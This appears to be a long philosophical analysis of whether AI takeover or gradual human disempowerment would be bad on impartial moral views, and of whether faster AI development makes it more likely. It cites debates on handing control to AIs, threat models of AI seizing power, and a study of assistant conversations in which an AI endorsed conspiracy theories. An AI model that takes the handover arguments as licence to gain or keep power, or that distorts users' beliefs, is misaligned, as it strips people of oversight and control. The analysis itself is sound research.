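The usual argument for caring so much about distant galaxies comes from Bostrom (2003). He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each supported 10 billion biological humans, 10²³ people could live there at once. Computers powered by the stars could simulate far more, about 10³⁸ human lives a century. Even counting only biological humans, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom calls this loss astronomical waste.

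Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put reducing the risk of catastrophe ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of their potential, while a catastrophe that prevented their settlement would lose all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, he estimates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

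AI rule does not destroy intelligent life, so Bostrom's argument applies to it only if the AIs would make much less of the universe than people would. The loss from comfortable powerlessness is (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*), or almost 1 − *a*. If *a* is 0, reducing the risk of AI rule by one percentage point is worth the full 10 million years of delay. It is worth 5 million years if *a* is 0.5, and 100,000 if *a* is 0.99. The argument therefore holds even if the AIs would use the universe fairly well, but it fails if *a* is 1 or more.

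Many writers take it for granted that this outcome has little value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction as futures of roughly zero value. Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if living standards did not fall, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards its own ends. That is clearly a loss for humanity, but viewed impartially, it is a loss overall only if the AIs' ends are worth less than the ones people would have chosen.

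### Barnett's case against preferring human rule

Matthew Barnett disputes that assumption in a forum post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He argues that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, have no clear reason to prefer human rule. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave the universe empty, but AIs that replaced humanity would probably build their own civilisation, whose members might have experiences and preferences that matter as much as ours. Barnett thinks people who apply the astronomical waste argument to AI confuse replacing humanity with losing all future value.

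Barnett finds little support for two reasons why AIs that shared human preferences might do more good than AIs that did not: that they would be more likely to be conscious, and that they would be more likely to fill the universe with conscious beings. Developers would train both kinds of AI largely on the same human data, so neither need be more alien than the other. Few people are total utilitarians, and apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, for instance for meat. Many would also rather preserve wild habitats than replace them with data centres full of happy digital minds. Barnett expects that people who had aligned AI would mainly spend their wealth on themselves. A small and very rich human population might then have less total well-being than a much larger population of poorer AIs.

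Odd goals would not make the AIs' lives worthless either. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious beings who enjoy making paperclips, and notes that people get real satisfaction from owning luxury watches, which is not a much nobler aim. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects unaligned AIs to share many human moral concepts. He is as willing to give them some control of the future as he would be to give it to human children, who need not share his exact values. Every human generation already dies and leaves the world to successors with somewhat different values.

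Barnett still thinks alignment matters, because he cares about the people alive today and thinks aligned AI would be much better for them. But he claims that anyone who prefers human rule for the sake of the far future, rather than for these people, needs evidence that AIs would do worse. If they have none, he suspects they value the human species as such, a view he calls human species preservationism and rejects as a form of speciesism.

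The demand for evidence is fair, but ignorance about *a* does not make its expected value 1. If someone thinks that values of 0 and 1.2 are equally likely, their expected value should be 0.6. To get an expected value of 1, they would have to be confident that the AIs would do about as well as people, or think that the chance of the AIs doing much better balances the chance of their doing much worse.

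### Why the AIs might do worse

Christiano, who has written about when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, is wary of comparing AIs to children. He thinks comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. That might be valuable, but he sees no reason to assume so. He also points out that an AI may deserve kind treatment without being a good choice to run the universe, though people who sympathize with AIs tend to conflate the two.

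Christiano nevertheless thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction leaves an empty universe, this means an *a* above 0.9. For unaligned AI as a whole, he guessed that its own activities might recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, which makes *a* about 0.25. He said that more thought could move the figure down to 0 or up to more than 90 per cent.

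Greenblatt arrives at a similar range. He guesses that AIs that had seized power would achieve 10 to 30 per cent of the value of human control, whereas intelligent aliens might achieve 50 to 90 per cent. His figure for AIs is lower even though they learn from human writing and aliens do not, but it applies only to AIs that have taken over. He would think better of AIs that had the chance and held back. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* treats a takeover as only moderate evidence of bad values, since developers might give an AI good values but fail to make it cooperative. Gradual disempowerment would not provide even that evidence, because the AIs would never seize power.

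Greenblatt disagrees with Barnett mainly about where most of the value would come from. In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argued that beings created specifically to have wonderful lives could contain far more value per unit of computing power than beings going about their ordinary business. If such lives contain a thousand times as much value per unit, and a civilisation devotes 1 per cent of its resources to them, that 1 per cent produces about ten times as much value as the other 99 per cent. A small altruistic minority could therefore determine nearly all of the value of *a*, even though most people are selfish. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to move towards values like his own as they reflect, and is less confident that AIs would.

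Barnett replied that an AI which made itself extremely happy for selfish reasons would produce as much value as one that made somebody else equally happy. That is correct for a utilitarian. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have no reason to create many others, so there would be far fewer of them to enjoy the universe. They could not settle whether AIs would be selfish in this sense. Greenblatt thought current training methods were more likely to produce AIs that wanted particular outcomes in the world than AIs that wanted pleasant experiences for themselves.

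Another commenter offered a toy model of why a utilitarian should expect human rule to serve utilitarian values better than rule by an unaligned AI. Imagine a million possible value systems that use familiar human moral concepts. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including utilitarianism, and gives each equal weight, so utilitarianism's share under human rule is one in 1,000. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the whole million, so utilitarianism's expected share is one in a million. In this model, human rule is 1,000 times better for utilitarian values because some humans are already known to be utilitarians.

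Barnett objected that future generations also draw their values afresh, and that hardly anyone held utilitarian views 500 or 1,000 years ago. The commenter answered that children share much more of their parents' background than AIs do. The model supports a lower *a* for AIs, but the factor of 1,000 depends on treating their values as random. AIs trained on human writing would draw from a much narrower range, and the advantage of human rule would shrink as their values came closer to the human 1,000.

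Human rule also keeps options open. If people came to believe that AIs would make better use of the universe, they could still hand over control later, but they could not reverse a permanent loss of control. Christiano makes this argument for alignment even though he thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Barnett thinks it assumes too much about humanity, because an option is valuable only to the extent that its holders would use it well. Even so, a small chance that people would use it well is worth a great deal if *a* is low, and those who doubt humanity's judgement have to explain why they trust the less familiar judgement of the AIs more.

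### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence soon would kill everyone. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, they write that minds of every kind matter and that humanity should build superintelligence one day. But they expect AIs built by anything like today's methods to make almost nothing of value by any broad-minded standard, which puts *a* close to 0. Superintelligent AI might not be conscious, and even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds.

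Soares illustrates this with a parable. A superintelligence burns the Earth and every other inhabited planet it reaches to power puppet shows that fill galaxies. Vaguely human-shaped figures perform elaborate dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. No two speeches are the same, so the shows are complex, but they have no audience. Even the AI is gone, because it had itself dismantled to make room for more shows. Anyone who is content with a future because it is complex, or because something in it achieves its goals, should be content with this one.

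Yudkowsky and Soares add that respect for many different values is a reason not to hand the universe to the first superintelligence, because most possible minds do not share this respect. A mind that wanted every available resource would prevent other civilisations from ever existing. The parable shows that a future run by AIs could be worthless, but not how likely that is. Yudkowsky and Soares base their confidence on their general view that training gives developers little control over what an AI wants.

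As evidence on the other side, Barnett points out that octopuses are probably conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it may arise fairly easily in complex minds. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information rather than by what it is made of. But an octopus has neurons, a body to protect and a history of natural selection, so it is only indirect evidence about whether computers could be conscious. Barnett's conclusion depends less on consciousness for utilitarians who think that satisfying preferences is what matters, but they have to explain which preferences count, since even a plant that grows towards the light has something like a preference.

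Doubts about whether computers can be conscious should lower *a* less than one might expect. If they can't be, a human-led future couldn't include happy digital minds either and would have to rely on biological lives. On Bostrom's figures, that would shrink its potential by a factor of roughly 10¹⁵. An evaluator who weights each possibility by its stakes will therefore focus mostly on the one where digital minds can be conscious. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues similarly that digital minds account for nearly all expected future well-being, even for someone who thinks they are probably impossible.

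The remaining, narrower doubt is whether the particular AIs in charge would be conscious or would create conscious beings. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that they would, and that their civilisation would be half as good per unit as a flourishing human-led one if so and worth nothing if not. Then *a* is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

### Futures that are worse than an empty universe

Soares's *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* sorts possible futures on a scale from strong utopia, which achieves at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value, to strong dystopia, which is about as bad as physically possible. An empty universe is near the middle. A universe full of conscious beings can be better or worse than an empty one, so *a* can be negative.

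Animals seem to have evolved pain because it guides their behaviour. Even without being cruel, an AI that was indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker systems with some equivalent of pain if that were the most efficient way to make them work. But pain may be a crude tool that more intelligent systems can do without. Greenblatt allows that AIs with distorted preferences about humans could create futures somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than ones where somebody set out to cause as much suffering as possible.

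If *a* is −0.5, comfortable powerlessness is worth −0.4999999996 and extinction by the same AIs is worth −0.5. Extinction that leaves no successors is worth 0, so it ranks above both. The people in their comfortable galaxy might not know that the rest of the universe contained more misery than anyone had ever experienced. Someone who gives suffering extra weight should lower *a* further, because with that weighting even a civilisation in which most beings were happy could count as worse than nothing.

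Human rule carries a similar risk. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and leaving them unaligned. People might keep control of the future by holding vast numbers of conscious AIs in conditions that no person would accept. Such a future might meet the definition of flourishing, which covers only how people live and what they decide, but an impartial evaluator could not give it a value of 1. Giving flourishing a value of 1 therefore assumes that people treat digital minds decently.

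### Whether AIs could do better than people

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that in the best future, people no longer make most important decisions. AIs could be wiser and more virtuous than any human, and could decide quickly enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Every earlier society has made terrible moral mistakes, so ours is probably making some too. Bentham's Bulldog gives wild animal suffering as a possible example, and suspects that most people would not care much even if a superintelligent AI told them it was important.

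The gains could be enormous. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a future nobody steers by moral values is probably worth less than a tenth of one that follows a good compromise between reasonable moral theories, and that the compromise is worth less than a tenth of a future that follows the correct theory, if there is one. If human rule led to the unsteered future, and we set the value of that future at 1, AIs that followed the compromise would have an *a* above 10, and AIs that found and followed the correct theory would have an *a* above 100. These ratios depend on the belief that most of the possible value lies in a narrow range of futures. They also compare the AIs with what people would do by default, but in a flourishing future people might take AI advice and choose much better.

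Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only to AIs that were aligned, good at philosophy, consistent in their preferences, willing to change their values in response to good arguments, and already proven on less important decisions. Under gradual disempowerment, AIs would gain power whether or not they met these conditions. Competition would favour the AIs that grew fastest, and Bentham's Bulldog expects that, without deliberate guidance, the values that last will be the ones that spread best. The argument for a very high *a* therefore supports choosing the successors carefully, but gives little reason to expect a good outcome from AIs that came to power because they were cheap.

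Some handovers would not leave people powerless. Bentham's Bulldog compares the proposal to representative democracy, in which voters also leave most decisions to others. Voters can remove their representatives, so the comparison fails if the handover is permanent. If people could remove the AIs, they would still hold power in the relevant sense.

Human rule may also be worse than the word "flourishing" suggests. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* considers a small group of people who seize power. Developers reward AIs for being ethical, open-minded and kind far more than evolution or upbringing rewarded humans, and the essay finds that today's AIs live up to human moral standards better than people do. People who launch coups also tend to be unusually ruthless. If rule by such a group would have a value of only 0.2, an evaluator who put *a* at 0.3 should prefer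 the AIs to the group, while still preferring flourishing to both. But good behaviour under present conditions is weak evidence of how an AI would behave with unlimited power, and the essay acknowledges that training might also reward selfishness in AIs far more capable than people.

Soares agrees that people should not run the universe forever without superintelligent help. He guesses that if humanity could never build superintelligence, it would have only a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of its part of the universe, and would otherwise eventually lose it to aliens or their AIs. He calls the numbers in that essay rough and unstable. His position shows that someone can have a low opinion of unaided human rule and still put *a* close to 0 for the AIs developers are likely to build.

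### Impartial views that count only existing people

A person-affecting view is impartial between the people it counts, but does not count the potential lives that dominate Bostrom's argument. If extra resources soon stop making people better off, this view ranks comfortable powerlessness close to flourishing and far above extinction, for much the same reasons as a self-interested person would. The value weight is then the average *q* of everyone alive today, and the ranking does not depend on whether the AIs fill other galaxies with joy or with something worthless.

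The result changes if people can keep benefiting from more resources without limit. Bostrom suggests that people alive today might survive long enough to settle the universe and use its resources to expand their minds and live for billions of subjective years. If 8 billion people shared the whole endowment equally, each would have half a galaxy, and even a single galaxy of a hundred billion stars would give each person about 12 stars. Someone who could make equally good use of every star would lose nearly everything under comfortable powerlessness, even on a view that gives no weight to potential children. The two results differ because they assume different rates at which extra resources lose their value, and person-affecting and total views can agree on that rate.

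Most people's lives today suggest that the value of extra resources falls quickly as a person gets more of them. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem vastly happier than many people of modest means. But Bostrom adds that future technology may offer much better ways to turn resources into well-being, so the evidence from today's billionaires may not apply to people who can enlarge their own minds.

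A strict person-affecting view would also find nothing wrong with AIs creating trillions of beings and torturing them, because those beings would not otherwise have existed. Many people reject that implication, and some of the view's defenders therefore count miserable future lives as bad without counting happy ones as good. The risk of suffering then dominates the ranking, and an empty universe looks better than almost any large civilisation, including a flourishing human one.

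The newsletter Future Matters quotes the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who think that even people who favour a view that leaves out potential lives should give those lives some value, because that view might be mistaken. On Bostrom's lower estimate of 10²³ potential people, giving each a weight of one in a billion would still make them count for as much as 100 trillion existing people, over 10,000 times the present population. This reasoning lets an unlikely theory outweigh a likely one merely because it involves larger numbers, and some philosophers refuse to compare theories in that way. It also gives no reason to prefer human rule unless AIs would provide fewer or worse lives.

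### Impartial views on which scale matters less

An impartial evaluator can count future lives and still hold that each further galaxy of them adds less than the one before. If *a* is 0 and value grows in proportion to a power of the resources that people hold, comfortable powerlessness is worth

*s*^*k*

where *k* is between 0 and 1, and a lower *k* makes extra resources lose value faster. Moderately diminishing returns hardly help. If *k* is 0.5, so that value grows with the square root of resources, a single galaxy is worth only about 0.000016 of a flourishing future. At 0.1 it is worth about 0.11, and *k* has to fall to about 0.03 before it is worth half.

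Some values are satiable, meaning that modest resources can nearly fulfil them. If what mattered was humanity's continuation, flourishing arts and sciences, and good lives for a few trillion people, a single galaxy would be more than enough. Comfortable powerlessness would then rank just below flourishing, with a small deduction if people's achievements meant less without power. A satiable view that also counts the good lives of AIs would rank human extinction well too if the AIs lived such lives, apart from the harm of killing everyone. Suffering complicates this ranking, because someone who thinks that a trillion happy lives are about enough may still think that every further tortured life is as bad as the last.

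Bostrom argues that mixed views of this kind still support his priorities. Diversity, for instance, might add less and less value as the population grew, but reducing existential risk would still come first as long as some important part of the good kept growing with the number of lives. Mixed views affect the ranking more than they affect those priorities. If satiable and linear values each supply half the worth of a flourishing future, and one galaxy fully meets the satiable half, comfortable powerlessness is worth about 0.5 + 0.5*a*. Even if *a* is 0, it is worth about half as much as flourishing.

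People with satiable values and people with linear values could also make a deal. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans keep the solar system and a generous supply of other resources, while morally reflective AIs decide what to do with the rest. Most people care mainly about what happens near Earth, so they would give up little that they want. For someone with linear values, the value of the deal would depend almost entirely on choosing the right AIs.

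### Valuing self-government for its own sake

A community's freedom to run its own affairs may matter even when somebody else would run them better. The previous discussion of freedom applied this idea to one person's good, but an impartial evaluator can apply it to humanity as a whole. If permanently losing self-government is a loss of *g* on the same scale, comfortable powerlessness is worth

*s* + (1 − *s*)*a* − *g*

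If *g* is 0.2, the AIs would have to achieve an *a* of more than 1.2 for comfortable powerlessness to be better than flourishing. Extinction also ends self-government, so subtracting *g* from both extinction and comfortable powerlessness doesn't change how they rank against each other.

A *g* as large as 0.2 needs defending. If self-government matters only because of what it adds to the lives of 8 billion people, it is negligible in a universe that could hold 10²³ people. It can affect the ranking only if its relative value does not shrink as the population grows, much as some people think an injustice cannot be cancelled by making enough other people happy. That position is coherent, but it gives up the simple addition that the astronomical waste argument depends on.

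Bentham's Bulldog suspects that democratic participation is valuable only for the decisions it produces. Children cannot vote, and nobody asks people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments to develop. These examples are weaker than they look, because children grow up and get the vote, and citizens can still replace the government that regulates medicine. People under permanent AI rule could not gain the vote or remove their rulers.

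A stronger argument is that digital minds may have the same claim to self-government as people. Bentham's Bulldog cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If those minds were conscious and had their own interests, human rule would exclude almost everyone from power. Giving each of them a vote would leave humans with almost no influence, but it would follow the democratic principle that those who live under a government should have a say in it. This argument would not apply to AIs without interests, or to a few AIs that ruled over countless others. It also raises the question of whether developers should be allowed to create so many voters, since whoever decided what those voters wanted would in effect decide every election.

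### How each view ranks the outcomes

In the table, "AI extinction" means extinction caused by the same AIs, and "empty extinction" means extinction that leaves no successors. For the views that add up all lives, the table uses the one-galaxy share.

| View | Ranking, best first | Where comfortable powerlessness stands |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up all lives, *a* = 0 | Flourishing, comfortable powerlessness, both kinds of extinction tied | Almost as bad as extinction |
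| Adds up all lives, *a* between 0 and 1 | Flourishing, comfortable powerlessness, AI extinction, empty extinction | Almost tied with AI extinction |
| Adds up all lives, *a* = 1 | Flourishing, comfortable powerlessness and AI extinction tied, then empty extinction | As good as flourishing |
| Adds up all lives, *a* above 1 | AI extinction, comfortable powerlessness, flourishing, empty extinction | Better than flourishing |
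| Adds up all lives, *a* below 0 | Flourishing, empty extinction, comfortable powerlessness, AI extinction | Worse than an empty universe |
| Counts only existing people, whose needs are satiable | Flourishing, comfortable powerlessness, both kinds of extinction tied | Close to flourishing |
| Counts only existing people, who gain equally from every extra star | Flourishing, comfortable powerlessness, both kinds of extinction tied | Far below flourishing |
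| Satiable values, AIs create nothing good or bad | Flourishing, comfortable powerlessness, both kinds of extinction tied | Close to flourishing |
| Values human self-government for its own sake, *a* = 1 and *g* = 0.2 | Flourishing, comfortable powerlessness and AI extinction tied, then empty extinction | A fifth worse than flourishing |

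## Judging whether faster AI development makes the outcome more likely

Most of the views above rank flourishing first, so people who hold them will want to know whether a faster pace makes comfortable powerlessness more likely. Pace means how soon people develop much more capable AI and put it to general use. "More likely" could mean that the outcome comes sooner, that its overall probability rises, or that it makes up a larger share of the futures without flourishing. A faster pace can make the outcome more likely in one of these senses and less likely in another.

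### Sooner, more probable, or a larger share of the bad futures

Suppose that comfortable powerlessness has a 50 per cent chance of happening eventually, whatever the pace of AI development. At a fast pace all of that chance falls before 2050, but at a slow pace only a fifth of it does. The chance by 2050 is then 50 per cent at the fast pace and 10 per cent at the slow one, even though speed has changed only the date. So we can't tell from a forecast with a deadline, such as Duvenaud's estimate of the chance of doom by 2100, whether speed makes a loss of power more likely or just earlier.

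The overall probability can also mislead. In these invented figures, fast development makes comfortable powerlessness more likely in case A and less likely in case B:

| | Flourishing | Comfortable powerlessness | Extinction | Comfortable powerlessness as a share of futures without flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow development | 30% | 50% | 20% | 71% |
| Fast development, case A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 78% |
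| Fast development, case B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 43% |

In case A, people lose power that they would have kept at a slower pace. In case B, people die who would have survived in comfort. Anyone who ranks flourishing first and extinction last should prefer slow development to both. If *q* takes its middle value of 0.75 and lives are equally long, the prospect is worth 0.675 of a flourishing life under slow development, 0.625 in case A and 0.525 in case B. Case B makes comfortable powerlessness less likely, so someone who judged speed only by its effect on that outcome would welcome case B, even though it is the worst of the three.

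For an impartial evaluator who thinks the AIs would create nothing of value and people would keep one galaxy, case A destroys two-thirds of the future's expected value, while case B destroys almost none.

Someone who has given up on flourishing and mainly hopes to survive will care most about how large a share of the futures without flourishing are comfortable but powerless. That share can fall even when comfortable powerlessness becomes more likely overall. If fast development led to 5 per cent flourishing, 55 per cent comfortable powerlessness and 40 per cent extinction, the probability of comfortable powerlessness would be 55 per cent instead of 50 under slow development, but its share would be 58 per cent instead of 71. It is safer to ask how speed affects each of the three probabilities.

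### How speed could cost people influence

Laws take years to pass, however fast AI improves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. He writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

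Suppose AI makes 5 per cent of a government's important decisions when lawmakers notice a problem, and a new law takes four years to come into force. By then, AI's share will have reached 10 per cent if it doubles every four years, but 80 per cent if it doubles every year. In the faster case, many of the officials who could have enforced the law may also have left. Governments can act faster in an emergency. They could also use AI to draft laws more quickly, but if they need AI to keep up, they have already given up some of the influence they wanted to protect.

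Faster AI development also makes human oversight a greater competitive disadvantage. A month of human review takes up about 4 per cent of a two-year product cycle but a third of a three-month one, so a firm that insists on the review loses much more ground to its rivals when cycles are short. Armies and governments face the same pressure to drop human review if their rivals let AI decide.

AI companies put this pressure on each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts responsible practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that a company that races to superintelligence to set an example leads others to race too. Both effects may be real, but competition for staff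 is most likely to spread practices that rivals can adopt without falling behind, which probably excludes keeping people in charge of decisions that AI could make faster.

People may also lose the skills they would need to take decision-making back from AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen in government. Institutions that move from one visible crisis to the next start to bypass human deliberation because they see it as a delay. Experts on slow-building risks leave because emergencies keep interrupting their work. Officials who let AI decide get less practice at deciding for themselves. Eventually, people still vote and hold office, but nobody has the expertise to contest what the AI recommends.

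Only some lost skills matter in this way. *Who's in Charge?* does not count it as a loss of power when people who have satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars. An official who can no longer tell whether an AI's ruling is lawful has lost something more important. Faster AI development makes such losses more likely because training takes years. A student who expects AI to do a lawyer's work before they qualify has little reason to start training, even if society would later need people who could check the AI's legal reasoning.

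Faster development also leaves less time for alignment research, and which outcome this makes more likely depends on how far the research has got. Nesov thinks that AIs would need to care only slightly about people to keep them alive and comfortable, but would have to care much more to leave them a real share of power. If developers can already make AIs care slightly, and more time would have let them make AIs care much more, rushing leads to comfortable powerlessness instead of flourishing, as in case A. If they can't yet make AIs care even slightly, rushing leads to extinction instead of comfortable powerlessness, as in case B. Slowing down could then make comfortable powerlessness more likely, because more people would survive.

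### Why a slower pace might change little

The basic argument for gradual disempowerment does not depend on how fast AI develops. Firms replace people because AI does the work better and more cheaply, and they would have the same reason to do so if AI took fifty years to get that good instead of five. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a similar point from OpenAI, that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Delay would not change that unless people became much more capable in the meantime. Extra time helps only if people use it to change who owns AI, who can overrule it or what the law lets it decide.

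Sahoo simulated how quickly people would lose the capacity to govern. Without countermeasures, they passed the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting AI decisions, together with guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, delayed this to 25 to 35 years but did not prevent it. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not a forecast from data. If institutions in a model always do better by bypassing people, they will eventually do so however fast AI develops. To change those incentives, Sahoo favors remedies such as protected budgets for preventing long-term problems and a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions even when AI would be quicker.

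A slow transition might even be worse, because people would have longer to become dependent. A profession might, for example, stop training newcomers once AI can do the junior work. If careers last 40 years and its members are evenly spread by age, seven-eighths of those who learned the job without AI would still be working after 5 years, but only a quarter after 30. A society that regretted the transition would therefore have far fewer people who knew how to run things after 30 years than after 5.

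Sudden changes are also easier to notice. Voters would probably react if AI replaced a million office workers in a month, but they might accept the same loss spread over twenty years. Sahoo expects each step of a gradual loss to look like a sensible response to technical constraints. However, Sahoo also argues that visible crises draw attention away from slow structural problems. A shock therefore protects people's influence only if they recognise that they are losing it. After a wave of sudden layoffs, for example, a government might spend all its effort on emergency relief and none on who controls the AI.

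AI development could also slow down after people have lost control. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov imagines that the first AIs able to develop technology without human help might become more worried than people about building a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align. Influential groups of these AIs could then impose a lasting pause, perhaps for decades, if society had already handed over enough control. If this scenario is possible, slow progress towards superintelligence does not guarantee that people are still in charge. One commenter thought it unlikely and expected any such AI to favour acceleration.

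### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which an AI pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. The table groups them by what goes wrong and adds a judgement about what each group would do to human influence:

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's examples | Likely effect on human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bad timing or design | An early pause seems pointless and makes people less willing to pause later. Poor regulation adds paperwork without reducing risk. A brief pause turns into a permanent ban | Usually little gain. A permanent ban could keep people in charge, but they would lose the benefits of superintelligence |
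| Work moves elsewhere | Less scrupulous developers or states carry on. An exemption for national security shifts work to the military. Parties to a treaty cheat, or accuse each other of cheating | Fewer people have a say over AI, and the public knows less about it |
| Political backlash | No disaster follows, which discredits those who warned of one. The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and intensifies international rivalry. Some campaigners become extremists. AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers. A recession makes people fight over limited resources | Agreement on any later rules becomes harder |
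| Danger builds up | People stay exposed to existing AI and to other risks that better AI could have reduced. Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends | People may face a faster transition than the one they avoided |
| Heavy enforcement | Governments build a strong control apparatus, and the future becomes more totalitarian | Most people lose influence to a few other people |

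Bostrom calls these failures quite plausible but gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also says a failed campaign might still bring more money for safety work.

The risk depends on the kind of pause. A developer ahead of its competitors can use its lead to take extra precautions. This pause needs no new enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom notes that current leads last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more risk of militarisation and of staying in place too long. An international ban with good verification could close the loophole for military work, but it would be the most likely to become permanent, and enforcing it might lead towards a global totalitarian system. Bostrom also suggests a more limited option, in which the United States and China would suspend large training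 runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

Choosing how long to pause AI development is awkward for someone worried about gradual disempowerment, because a few months' lead is too short for laws and schools to adapt, and the pauses that last long enough are the most likely to concentrate power.

Bostrom also argues that a pause improves safety most if it comes late, when developers have a system nearly ready to deploy, because they can then test that system and use it in safety research. He expects very rapid progress on safety for weeks or months, followed by diminishing returns. This is a good argument about alignment, but a late pause would do little against a gradual loss of influence. By the time such a system existed, firms and governments might have spent years reorganising themselves around weaker AI, and a few months of testing would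 not undo that.

Nesov responds to the listed worry that a pause leaves people exposed to other dangers. Nesov argues that humanity itself will create almost all the existential risks it faces over the next thousand years or so. Preventing them might be no harder than enforcing a lasting pause on AI, so a world that managed the pause could probably manage its other self-made risks too. Opponents of a pause can't consistently say that it is too hard to coordinate and also assume that a world that had coordinated one would be helpless against engineered diseases or nuclear war.

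The reply is strong against the claim that humanity needs superintelligence soon to save it from itself, but some kinds of coordination are easier than others. Advanced AI depends on large data centres and specialised chips, which inspectors can find, while a small laboratory might be able to make a dangerous pathogen. A short delay by one company would also be almost no evidence of what the whole world could coordinate to do. Nesov accepts that the reply doesn't defeat the argument for speed based on people who will die of old age during a long pause, although that argument puts the people alive today ahead of the whole future of humanity.

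Nesov's reasoning also applies to gradual disempowerment. A world that could hold competing companies and states to a pause could probably also hold them to rules that kept people in charge of important decisions. The ability to choose a pace might therefore protect people more than a slow pace would. If AI slowed down only because chips were scarce or investors lost interest, people would have more time but would be no better able to hold companies and states to such rules.

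### Evidence from AI already in use

*Who's in Charge?*, from January 2026, describes itself as the first large-scale analysis of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It looked for three ways a conversation could disempower its user: by giving them false beliefs about reality, by making moral or other value judgements for them, or by taking over actions that ought to reflect their own values.

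Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user. The ratings mostly measure potential harm because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards. Still, there were some signs of actual harm. Some users acted on conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed, and others sent personal messages the AI had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

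The researchers also studied conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to rise, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released its Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 models at about that time, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

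Even if better models caused the rise, this would not show that faster development makes disempowerment more likely. With slower development, the same models might have had the same effect a few years later. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would need to compare these users with people who received equally capable models more gradually. Another limitation is that the study measures people's influence over their own beliefs and actions. A person could have only honest and helpful conversations with AI and still lose all influence over the direction of civilisation.

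Another of the study's findings supports the view that pace matters little. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than average. A model trained to judge whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. If companies train AI to please users, competition could make it more disempowering whether new models appear every month or every three years. The researchers add that users may have a lasting wish to defer to AI, which would not depend on pace either.

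Figures on how much work people delegate to AI have similar limits. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), and Anthropic says this speeds up development of the next model. This shows how far delegation can go at a company with strong reasons to use the AI it builds, but not who makes the decisions. Control also depends on how staff review the code. They might keep control even if AI wrote all of it, provided they understood it and could reject it, but could lose control at 50 per cent if they approved whatever they received. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, similarly separates whether machines should govern people from how much work and decision-making people should delegate to them.

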